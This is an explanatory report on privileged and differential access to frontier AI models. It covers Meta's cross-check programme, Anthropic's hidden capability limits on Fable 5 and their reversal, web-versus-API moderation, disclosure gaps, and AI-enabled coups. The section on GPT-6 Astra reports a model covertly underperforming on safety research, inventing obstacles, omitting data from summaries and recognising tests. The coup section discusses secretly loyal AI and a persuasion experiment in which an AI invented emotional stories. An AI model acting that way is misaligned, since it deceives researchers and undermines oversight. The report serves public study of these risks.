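*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement for enterprise customers, after they complained that it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would eventually give them the privacy of zero retention. It uses software that checks for suspicious patterns across requests, without requiring staff to read them. Members of the Cyber Verification Program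 still normally have their data retained.

Automated monitoring protects customers from curious employees, though the software still has to scan the text. It can't complete an investigation. Before a company accuses anyone, a person should read what the user asked, and the user should have a chance to explain it. As a compromise, the customer could store the full conversations while the developer keeps the alarms and basic records. After a serious alarm, the customer would have to show the relevant conversation to an agreed reviewer or lose its access. A dishonest customer could still destroy the evidence, but it would then lose its access.

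### Meta's cross-check programme

Social media offers a well-documented precedent for exempting important users from rules that apply to everyone else. Facebook, now part of Meta, normally removed posts that it judged to break its rules, but under a programme called cross-check, posts by people on special lists stayed up while staff reviewed them again. A post could go through up to five reviews before the company acted, and it stayed up if it passed any one of them.

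In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described Facebook's cross-check programme using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program* (Hou, 2021) reports that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had told its Oversight Board, a group of outsiders who review its moderation, that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions". This was true in the sense that, on the Board's later figures, about 0.01% of the content Meta identified for enforcement reached the reviewers with the widest discretion. But Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so that share would come to about 10,000 posts daily.

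In the best-known case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. They received 56 million views before Facebook removed them. Facebook's normal penalty was to disable the account, but it let Neymar keep his.

#### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board's December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* found that a decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average, and about 12 days in the United States. One post waited 222 days. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether the extra review made its decisions more accurate. It described the programme as a protection for people such as journalists in war zones, but it had clearer criteria for adding business partners, including how much money they brought in. A single employee could add someone to a list, and nobody had to review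 the decision.

Meta also had outright exemptions, called "technical corrections", which automatically blocked enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account. Different teams granted these separately, and Meta admitted that the combined exemptions had inadvertently shielded some accounts from a wide range of penalties. Two-person approval might not have prevented this, because each exemption could have looked reasonable on its own. An AI company faces the same danger if separate teams relax the same customer's cyber filters, biology filters and data retention rules. Someone needs to review all of each account's exemptions together.

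The Board could question and criticise Meta, but it couldn't compel the company to produce evidence. It first learned of cross-check by asking Meta how it had treated Donald Trump's account. During the later review it asked 74 questions, of which Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partially and five not at all. Meta refused to hand over the main list, citing privacy, and after almost five months supplied a version without names.

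The Board made 32 recommendations to Meta. It said that at least two people from different teams should approve each addition to a list, and that nobody with a personal or business relationship to the user should decide. Meta should review every entry at least once a year, remove repeat offenders and let them appeal. It should also let users apply to join the lists, and publicly label the accounts of politicians and business partners on them. The Board thought that internal audits would not be enough without external ones.

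#### What Meta changed

According to Nick Clegg's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), which Meta updated in March 2023, the company would adopt 11 of the Board's recommendations fully and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and rejected five.

Meta could accept a proposal "in part" and still leave out its main point. It put two-person approval in this category but declined to involve a second employee, because that would take staff away from urgent work. It offered training, audits and quality checks instead. For outright exemptions, it did accept that teams with separate managers should take part. The extra effort is reasonable there, since an exemption can do more damage than a delay. Meta refused to label accounts, arguing that this would make them targets, and refused to take applications because people would try to game the system.

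By mid-2023, the reforms had cut Meta's list of outright exemptions by 55%, cleared its backlog for listed users and reduced the time to resolve 90% of cases by 96%, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. These figures don't show whether the remaining exemptions were justified. The Board was only partly responsible for the reforms, since Meta had already set criteria for the lists, reduced the number of employees who could add to them and introduced annual reviews before the Board published its opinion. Haugen's disclosures probably did as much to start the reforms as any formal procedure. The Board did keep some influence. The staff who run cross-check consulted it in March 2025 about extending the programme to more users, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

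#### Where the comparison fails

Most users on Meta's lists got a delay and a second opinion, whereas an AI exemption can give someone an ability they didn't have before. Meta's outright exemptions are a closer match for AI exemptions. Meta could also delete a harmful post, even if late, but an AI company can't take back an answer. Meta couldn't ask listed users to accept special duties because it didn't tell them they were listed. AI companies are better placed to do this because vetted customers apply for access and agree to conditions, though contractors and staff may not.

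The biggest difference between posts and AI answers is that posts are public. Anyone who saw Neymar's post could report it, and journalists could ask why it was still there. An AI model's answer normally has one reader, who has no reason to complain.

### An invented case of misuse

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests how well new models can break into computers, and has access to one with the cyber filters off. Over six evenings she uses it to write an exploit for remote-access software common in hospitals. She gives the exploit to a friend, who waits four months and then uses it to steal patient records and demand a ransom.

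The hospital will discover the theft, but its investigators will probably find nothing in the code linking it to the AI company. The engineer's manager sees only her test results, which are fine. A classifier that raises alarms without blocking responses would flag her evening sessions, but also her legitimate work.

A reviewer from another department who reads a random sample of sessions has the best chance of catching her. If the reviewer reads 5% of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one of the six sessions is about 26%. Reading 20%, which is feasible for a small team, raises it to about 74%. The reviewer must also recognise the problem, which is easy if the company keeps a list of approved targets and the hospital software isn't on it. Without such a list, the session looks like ordinary testing. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, they will be gone by the time of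 the theft. A colleague might also notice something, but whether they report it may depend on the legal protection for whistleblowers.

If someone does find out, the engineer has to answer to her employer, which can dismiss her, and perhaps to a criminal court. If her access lasted longer than the test, whoever approved it should have to explain why. But if four people shared an administrator account and the one who set up the exemption has left, the company may never find out who it was.

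It is much less clear who holds the company accountable. Unless the law requires a report, its managers could dismiss the engineer quietly, and the hospital would never learn where the exploit came from. If she had worked for a vetted security firm, the firm would have had to answer to the AI company, which could withdraw its access. The AI company itself has no such overseer. An outside auditor with the right to inspect the exemptions and the logs could fill that role, and would be needed even more if the person misusing the model ran the company.

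## What excluded users and the public are told

An auditor can read restricted records, but everyone else sees only what appears on the screen and what the company chooses to publish.

Suppose a biologist asks a public model about a viral protein and gets a less complete answer than a vetted colleague would. The company could tell her that the model withheld something, so that she can look elsewhere. It could tell her why, so that she can argue that the filter made a mistake. It could also tell her that other people can get the full answer, so that she can apply for the same access. If it names those people, outsiders can check whether the company favours its friends.

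Companies often disclose only part of their access arrangements. While Anthropic's contractors worked without the biology classifiers, the public knew that Anthropic blocked certain biology questions and why, but nobody outside could have known that about 50,000 raters faced no such block. Anthropic disclosed more in the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which explains that vetted people and organisations get relaxed filters and names the programmes that admit them, but doesn't list the members.

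A company can also describe a filter publicly without telling users when it affects an answer. The biologist may have read that the model sometimes withholds answers and still not know whether it withheld this one. Anthropic tried running a filter this way for about a day.

### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. One paragraph in the card described limits on help with "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The examples included designing specialised chips and the software that spreads training across many computers. Users can see when Fable 5's cyber and biology filters hand a request to a weaker model, but these new limits would "not be visible to the user".

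The passage drew attention within hours, and Willison (2026) copied it onto his blog. According to the passage, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. Anthropic might change the prompt before the model received it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. thezvi quotes another line from the original card, in which Anthropic promised that Claude "will still respond helpfully to user requests". That promise is hard to reconcile with deliberately making some answers less effective.

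Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these used Claude as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. They probably used it more than average, which would lower the share, but a company that trains language models could still have run into the limits every day.

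#### The reason and the reaction

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that enforcing the rule with filters would avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate these terms". In the revised card, Anthropic explains more fully that it worries other developers might use Claude to build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards. It is uncertain how severe this risk is.

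*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes critics who felt that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly published models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Others objected that Anthropic was keeping this kind of help for itself.

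Telling users about the limit would resolve Lambert's complaint about concealment, but not Neyshabur's objection. thezvi argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were competitive, to stop others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but made a serious mistake by hiding the limit.

#### The reversal

On June 10, about a day after the release, Anthropic announced it would make the limits visible. It admitted it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Starting that week, flagged requests would trigger the same visible fallback as cyber and biology requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

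Anthropic kept the restriction. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Anthropic also replaced the passage in the system card on June 11. The changelog records the replacement, but the new passage omits the old wording and the traffic estimate, so readers who want those have to find a copy like Willison's. A company that corrects a safety document should keep the earlier version alongside it, because that version shows what the company was prepared to do.

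Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic had meanwhile added national security as another reason for the restriction, because it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their own AI chips. The reason matters to anyone who wants an exemption. If Anthropic is worried about developers with poor safeguards, a careful safety group has a strong case. If it is worried about competition, a rival has no case, however careful it is. If it is worried about foreign adversaries, the decision may depend on where the applicant works. An applicant can't tell which of these worries to address from a notice that mentions only "frontier LLM development".

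### The case for hiding a limit

When it apologised, Anthropic also explained why it had chosen hidden limits. People can probe a filter if they can see when it acts. If one of 32 phrases in a request triggers the filter, an attacker can find that phrase in five tries by removing half of the remaining phrases each time, and then reword it. A visible filter therefore has to recognise many versions of the same request, and building one takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden limit more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms.

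This is an advantage, and honest users benefit too, because a narrower filter affects fewer of their requests. How much it helps against a dishonest user depends on how easily they can check the answer.

A criminal who asks for an exploit can test it on a spare computer. If a hidden limit made the AI write faulty code, he finds out in minutes, and after several failures he can roughly tell that its answers are being limited, as a notice would have told him. Hiding the limit works better against a company that wants advice on training a large model, because the company may spend weeks and a lot of money before it discovers that the advice was bad.

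But hidden limits do the most harm to honest users in the same situations, when an answer is hard to check. Suppose a scientist is comparing two ways of training a small language model and asks Fable 5 to write the code for both. The filter misclassifies one method as frontier work and weakens its code. That method then performs badly, and she reports that it doesn't work. Ordinary model mistakes tend to vary, so she has some chance of catching them by asking again. A hidden limit would push every answer on the subject in the same direction, and another researcher who repeated the experiment with the same model could get the same false result.

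Security work has a similar problem. If a penetration tester unknowingly receives a spoiled exploit, the attack fails, and the tester may tell a hospital that its system is safe. A notice that the answer had been filtered would have prompted the tester to use another tool or apply for verification.

A false alarm can waste much more of a researcher's time if it is hidden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher loses five minutes to a visible false alarm and two eight-hour days to a hidden one, hunting for a fault in the code. One hidden false alarm then wastes as much time as 192 visible ones, so a visible filter could misfire a hundred times as often as a hidden one and still waste less time.

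Hidden limits also make people doubt answers that nobody has altered. Someone who trained models for a living couldn't tell which answers to trust, though a novelist had no reason to worry about a measure that affected 0.03% of traffic. The side effects can also be hard to control, as Anthropic found when early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

Overall, the case for telling users that a filter acted is stronger than the case against. A company can also tell them what subject was filtered without revealing which words triggered the filter. An attacker can still probe the filter, but repeated probing leaves a record of blocked requests that the company can investigate.

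Concealment is easier to justify when it targets a single account. If staff already have evidence that someone is building a weapon, notifying them may prompt them to switch to another company's model before anyone can act. Unlike Anthropic's hidden limits, this kind of concealment also leaves other users' answers unchanged. A named person should have to approve it, and it should end on a fixed date.

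### When a model holds back by itself

A model may also deliberately give a user a poor answer without anyone at the company intending it. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI first noticed Astra's abnormal behavior on August 20. Its researchers found that Astra abandoned solutions that worked, demanded unnecessary preparation and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched models.

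To measure the effect, OpenAI made pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. According to the main result, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

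Open refusals explained little of this gap. When OpenAI left them out, it fell from six percentage points to five, and it fell to 4.7 when OpenAI also left out cases where Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that Astra's doubts were linked to the poor work, though it doesn't prove that they caused it.

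OpenAI also searched the records of its employees' everyday use of Astra. Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of requests about safety and alignment and 0.11% of those about capabilities. It openly refused safety requests more often, 1.63% of the time. But the 0.25% counts only cases where Astra wrote the decision down, and the paired tests suggest that it often held back without doing so. In one case, a researcher asked for data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

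To the person reading the answer, this looks the same as Anthropic's hidden limit. But Anthropic had chosen its limit and could replace it within days, while OpenAI had not chosen Astra's behaviour, its monitors mostly missed it, and it still doesn't know the exact cause. OpenAI did find that one of the automated graders used in training sometimes scored quiet withholding higher than an open refusal or a complete answer. A company can't show a notice for behaviour it fails to detect, so it first has to test for the behaviour and train it away.

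Being insiders didn't protect OpenAI's own researchers from the bad answers either. An exemption from a classifier wouldn't have helped, because the tendency was inside the model.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is consistent with that explanation. A cautious model might reasonably decline some of the tasks, such as training a model to evade monitoring. But as the researcher Neel Nanda pointed out, Astra could have told the user that it wouldn't help. The stalled project would then have lost minutes instead of days.

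Later models may be harder to check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning. Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, is deeply worried because this reasoning is becoming less informative.

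### Different answers on the web and through an API

The answer can also depend on how a person reaches the model. Most people use a website, while programmers can connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). In *Dual Standards*, a study published by the FOCI (Free and Open Communications on the Internet) workshop, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two routes give equally full answers.

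The researchers wrote 100 questions and statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive subjects such as crime. The set included "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" as well as openly hateful remarks. Over one week in October 2025, the researchers gave each one to both Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, once on the website and once through the API, and collected 400 answers.

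Two authors compared each pair of answers and decided together which was more "moderated", meaning more filtered or hedged. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, did the same separately. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge considered unequal.

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
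| Two of the authors | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter. All three judges lean that way, but the human result is very weak. If the two routes were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as the human judges' nine to five would occur about 42% of the time, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 for Gemini would occur about 12% of the time. Only Claude Haiku's verdicts are too lopsided to attribute to chance, but it agreed with the human judges on just 14 of the 100 ChatGPT pairs.

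The researchers also used a smaller program, trained to recognise censored text, to assess each answer separately. On average, it flagged 82% of the web answers and 58% of the API answers as moderated. For ChatGPT, it flagged more of the web answers (86%) than the API answers (26%), but for Gemini it flagged more of the API answers (89%) than the web answers (78%).

Some of the difference may be stylistic. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, and a longer answer has more room for warnings that a judge might count as moderation. Gemini, however, gave longer answers through the API. The researchers also put the same opening instruction in the system prompt on the API but at the start of the user's message on the web, and an instruction may have more effect in the system prompt.

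Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered only English, that it had no harmless questions for comparison, and that they can't tell whether Google or OpenAI chose any of the differences. The two routes produced different answers, and there is some evidence that ChatGPT's website was more cautious, but the results don't establish that either company deliberately gives programmers less filtered answers.

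Even a deliberate difference would lie outside the definition of differential access used here, because the same person can usually use both the website and the API. It would still matter for disclosure. Lipphardt and colleagues found that neither company tells users about different content policies for the two routes, so a student who got a guarded answer on the website wouldn't know to try the API. They recommend that regulators require companies to publish any such differences, and that researchers always report which route they used. Reporting the route takes almost no effort and would be useful even if the difference turned out to be small.

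### What companies leave out of public reports

System cards can run to hundreds of pages and still omit basic facts. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the card for GPT-6 Astra contained "barely any details" about an internal test of how often the model makes things up. The card didn't even include the number of questions, though it is hard to see how an attacker could use that information. A score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a test of 50 questions, but less than one point on a test of 5,000.

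For privileged access, the most useful facts would be similarly routine: how many accounts have each filter off, how many of those accounts belong to staff, to contractors and to customers, how many applicants the company rejected, and how many users lost access for misuse. If Anthropic had been required to publish the first figure every few months, someone would have had to count the contractors' accounts and might have noticed the mistaken exemption well before April 2026.

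Some omissions are justified. A company shouldn't publish an unrepaired software flaw, the exact wording that gets past a filter, or the name of an employee who can turn filters off. In each case, the company can explain who could use the information and what harm they could do. The danger often passes, and the company can then publish what it withheld. For example, it can describe a flaw once enough users have installed the repair.

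In the contractor case, Anthropic had good reason to say nothing while the filters were still off, since an announcement would have told 50,000 people that they could get dangerous answers. That reason ended when the company closed the gap in April, but it waited until August to disclose what had happened. Checking the old conversations took time, but Anthropic could have disclosed the basic facts in April and published its findings later.

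Whether to publish customers' names is a harder question. A list would let the public check for favouritism, but it would also show thieves whose accounts to steal. Secrecy does little to protect a large bank, since criminals already attack it, but being named may add much more risk for a laboratory with six employees. An AI company could therefore name its large customers and give only totals, by sector and country, for the rest.

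Readers of a redacted document can't judge whether the deletions were justified. Anthropic's September system card, for instance, links to a redacted version of the August Risk Report. A developer can make such a document more trustworthy by marking each cut and giving a general reason for it. The developer can also let an outside reviewer read the full text and say publicly whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusions, but this only works if the reviewer is free to publish an unfavorable answer.

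### Should evaluators say what access they have?

Outside evaluators sometimes keep quiet too, as METR did about its access to Fable 5. A METR employee who designs tests but doesn't run them said that if a developer refused METR the access it needed, METR would probably complain to the developer first and usually wait until the model's release to disclose the refusal publicly. The employee said METR would probably also tell the government if the missing access meant it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe.

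That order of events is reasonable for an unreleased model, since the evaluator may have agreed to keep the model's existence secret. It makes less sense for a public model like Fable 5. The public already knew that the model existed and had filters on AI development, so METR would have revealed very little by saying whether those filters applied to its own staff.

Some people also defended silence about exemptions by arguing that other groups would ask the developer for the same treatment. The developer can easily decline those requests. Silence protects evaluators from thieves only if all of them stay silent, because once evaluators without an exemption say they have none, as Apollo Research did, outsiders may guess that the silent ones have one.

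An evaluator should state which version of the model it tested, which filters were off, and whether it kept that access after the release. The public needs this information to interpret the results, because a filter can make a capable model look weak. The evaluator doesn't need to reveal who holds the access keys or where it stores them.

Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra shows that an evaluator can be open about the limits of its evidence. Apollo had early access to the model and concluded that its tests had lost much of their value because Astra so often recognised them as tests. Evaluators should secure the right to publish statements like this before they accept access, because afterwards they will have a reason to avoid annoying the company that provides it.

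## Exclusive access and the concentration of power

People who find out that a company gives a few users fuller answers can object, but objecting achieves little if those users have become too powerful to restrain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

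Much of their report concerns AI systems that replace soldiers and officials and are loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. The argument about exclusive access has four premises:

1. AI will surpass the best human experts at skills that help someone seize power, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategic planning.
2. A few people could have these skills at their command while everyone else has much weaker AI.
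3. Filters that stop the public from using AI in this way need not stop those few.
4. AI can do work that leaders now need other people to do, and those people can refuse.

If all four are true, someone who wants to seize power needs far fewer supporters than in the past.

### Skills that help someone seize power

Davidson and colleagues thought the models of April 2025 were too limited to help much with a coup. They worried about later models that would outperform the best experts, think many times faster than people and run in huge numbers. They estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

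Models have moved furthest towards this picture in hacking, as the tests of Mythos 5 on Chrome suggest. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described an experiment in persuasion on Reddit. The AI looked up the people it was arguing with, made up emotional stories to suit them, and scored better than nearly all human commenters. But Davidson was describing the study from memory, and the host didn't expect the researchers to publish it, because the forum bans AI from posing as a person.

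The evidence is thinnest for strategy. A model can learn to program from tests that its code passes or fails, but a political plan may take years to play out, and nobody can rerun history to test another plan. Davidson expects strategic skill to arrive later than coding and mathematics. The delay matters because a plotter has to judge whom to trust and when to act, and skill at finding software flaws doesn't help with either.

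### Rivals, open models and colleagues

A plotter with exclusive access to such skills would face no equally strong opponent. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI developers to shrink as training costs rise, as AI speeds up the leader's research, and perhaps as governments merge projects. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test.

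A company would find it harder to seize power if it were one of three close rivals than if it led alone. If its leaders used their best model to hack a government, the government could ask another company for help. Davidson says one reason weapons manufacturers don't stage coups is that a country buys from several of them, so they would all have to conspire. In its report, Forethought accepts that the risk of a coup is much higher with a single leading project, but considers it serious even with several.

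Models with published weights weaken the premise further. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, anyone with enough hardware could run a model as capable as Mythos by about mid-2027.

This doesn't settle the matter, because much can happen in six months. An attacker needs an unknown software flaw to work only once. Access to computing power is also unequal. A university that downloads a powerful model may be able to run only a few copies, while the leading company runs a million.

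Access to unfiltered models can also narrow within a company. Many employees have it now, but a company may restrict access as the models become more dangerous, and may need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work. Davidson and colleagues worry that chief executives would escape these restrictions. An executive could demand unmonitored access, arguing that it saves time or reduces the company's legal risk, and few employees are in a position to refuse.

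Cutting the number of people with unfiltered access from 1,000 to ten makes it less likely that one of them is a criminal, but it also leaves 990 fewer people who might notice what the remaining ten are doing.

### Filters that insiders can avoid

The third premise is the best supported, since some employees already use models that comply with any request. Insiders can also change the answers a model gives other people. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on internal deployment by Apollo Research, mentions a report that the system prompt of Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed it. Outsiders could examine Grok 3 because it was a public product, but they couldn't check for a similar instruction in a model that only the company's staff used.

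A company that lets its leaders bypass the filters can still log what they ask. Unfiltered access is most worrying when the person who has it can also turn off the logs.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how small groups take over countries. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. A plotter with a tenth of the army can capture the radio station and announce that the generals support him, and he may succeed because nobody contradicts him.

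Holding on to power takes more cooperation. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because discontent was widespread. If AI systems could do the work of the discontented officials and workers, their refusal to cooperate would matter less. If robots replaced the soldiers, they could carry out orders that no human army would obey.

Exclusive access doesn't provide any of this by itself. When the interviewer asked whether someone could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, Davidson answered that it was "a lot less clear". The most obvious use of a superior model would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems in the army and the government. Without that step, a coup would depend on something closer to science fiction, such as a hidden factory that builds new weapons within months.

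An AI company has exclusive access to its models by default, while a head of state would have to take it from the company. But the head of state could argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. A company can't make that argument, so it would have to hide the AI's loyalty. A new test could expose this years later if anyone had kept a copy of the model. Armies also use hundreds of different systems and check them for foreign interference, so Davidson thinks it may be very hard to control them all in secret.

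Employees are the main check on Anthropic's leaders for now. AI helps the company's researchers but hasn't replaced them, so the leaders still depend on hundreds of people who can resign or talk to a journalist. That check weakens with each job the company automates, and it never worked well against things employees don't know about.

### From access to use

Most people who could misuse their access never will. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and would have reason to hesitate, because a model trained to hide its loyalty to him might also be hiding aims of its own. Even a one-in-20 chance of handing the world to such a model should deter him.

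Davidson wasn't convinced, arguing that a company about to sell a model to everyone has already decided to accept this risk, and that adding a secret loyalty may not make the risk much worse. He conceded that a plotter would have to put the AI into the army faster than rivals did, and that fear of a hidden aim might prevent this.

The report also argues that some leaders who would never plan to seize power might take it if given an easy opportunity. Precautions can therefore be worthwhile even if a determined leader could remove them, just as a locked office stops people who would never break down a door. The same reasoning applies to abuses far smaller than coups.

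### Power that outsiders can't see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a slower route to the same result. Suppose a company repeatedly uses its best model to improve the next one. If most of the gains come from better software, the company doesn't need to build the huge data centres that would alert outsiders, so it could become much more powerful before anyone else knew.

A company with millions of AI workers might first gain economic power, since it could outcompete ordinary firms in almost any industry it entered. Unions would have little influence over a business with few human workers, and the company would have changed by the time regulators finished a months-long investigation. Governments might come to rely on its systems for intelligence or military planning, and then find it hard to refuse the company's requests. Elected officials would then have lost some of their ability to govern,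 without anyone having planned a coup.

In another of the primer's scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model. At first they keep the group small for an ordinary reason, to prevent leaks. Over time they begin to use the model for their own purposes, such as writing persuasive material or finding people's psychological weaknesses. A conventional abuse of corporate power would involve assistants and lawyers and leave a paper trail, but here the AI does the work.

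The primer offers these speculative scenarios as illustrations, and parts of them are easy to doubt. A company that dominated several industries would be highly visible, even if its research was not. And a company that wants to earn money from a model normally has to let customers use it, which reveals what the model can do. But companies sometimes keep a model to themselves for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

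### How a lead grows

An advantage of this kind can feed on itself if the people with the best model use it for AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* shows how with a short calculation. It assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computing power. It then supposes that an AI researcher raises the yearly gain from three to nine. Starting from an efficiency of E₀, the efficiency after t years is:

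without the AI researcher: E₀ × 3ᵗ

with the AI researcher: E₀ × 9ᵗ

The faster company makes a normal year's progress in half a year, since 9ᵗ = 3 when t = ½. The primer calls this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it is more natural to say that research goes twice as fast. Dividing the second line by the first gives the company's lead over a rival that started at the same level. This lead is 3ᵗ, which is a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

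The lead grows only because the rival has no AI researcher. If both companies have one, they stay level. The calculation also assumes a constant speed-up. In practice, each new model might speed up research further, or good ideas might become harder to find and slow it down.

#### Three or six months behind

Outsiders who eventually get the same model are better off, but a delay can still put them at a large disadvantage. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026), an advocate of equal access, expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and uses a forecast called the AI Futures model to estimate the effect of that lag. The table shows how many times faster AI would make software research for insiders and outsiders. The last column divides the insiders' figure by each of the outsiders' figures.

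| Date in the forecast | Insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 189 times |

The delay is the same in every row, but the advantage grows enormously because AI's contribution grows by a larger factor in each period of the forecast, so the same six months covers more and more progress. If the contribution instead doubled every year, someone six months behind would always be at a disadvantage of about 1.4 times (the square root of two).

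These numbers are illustrative. Nardo put question marks beside the outsiders' figures for June 2028, and thinks the table overstates the gap because outsiders will mostly do work where AI helps less than it does in software. Nobody has seen an AI system make research 84 times faster, let alone 1,700 times. But even if the exact figures are wrong, a delay that was harmless in 2025 may do harm in 2028 if progress is accelerating.

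#### What METR found at Anthropic

There is now some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At this pace, a six-month delay in access leaves outsiders as far behind as a one-year delay did before.

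The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. This makes it hard to say whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

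Anthropic staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with it on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence because people answered quickly and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Taken at face value, the polls suggest that insiders had twice as much help as outsiders vetted for Mythos 5.

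An outsider with access only to public models could have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that the acceleration appears only when unreleased models are counted. Anthropic had trained three such models between July and October. This supports the claim in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that important progress can happen out of public view, although in this case Anthropic invited METR to look.

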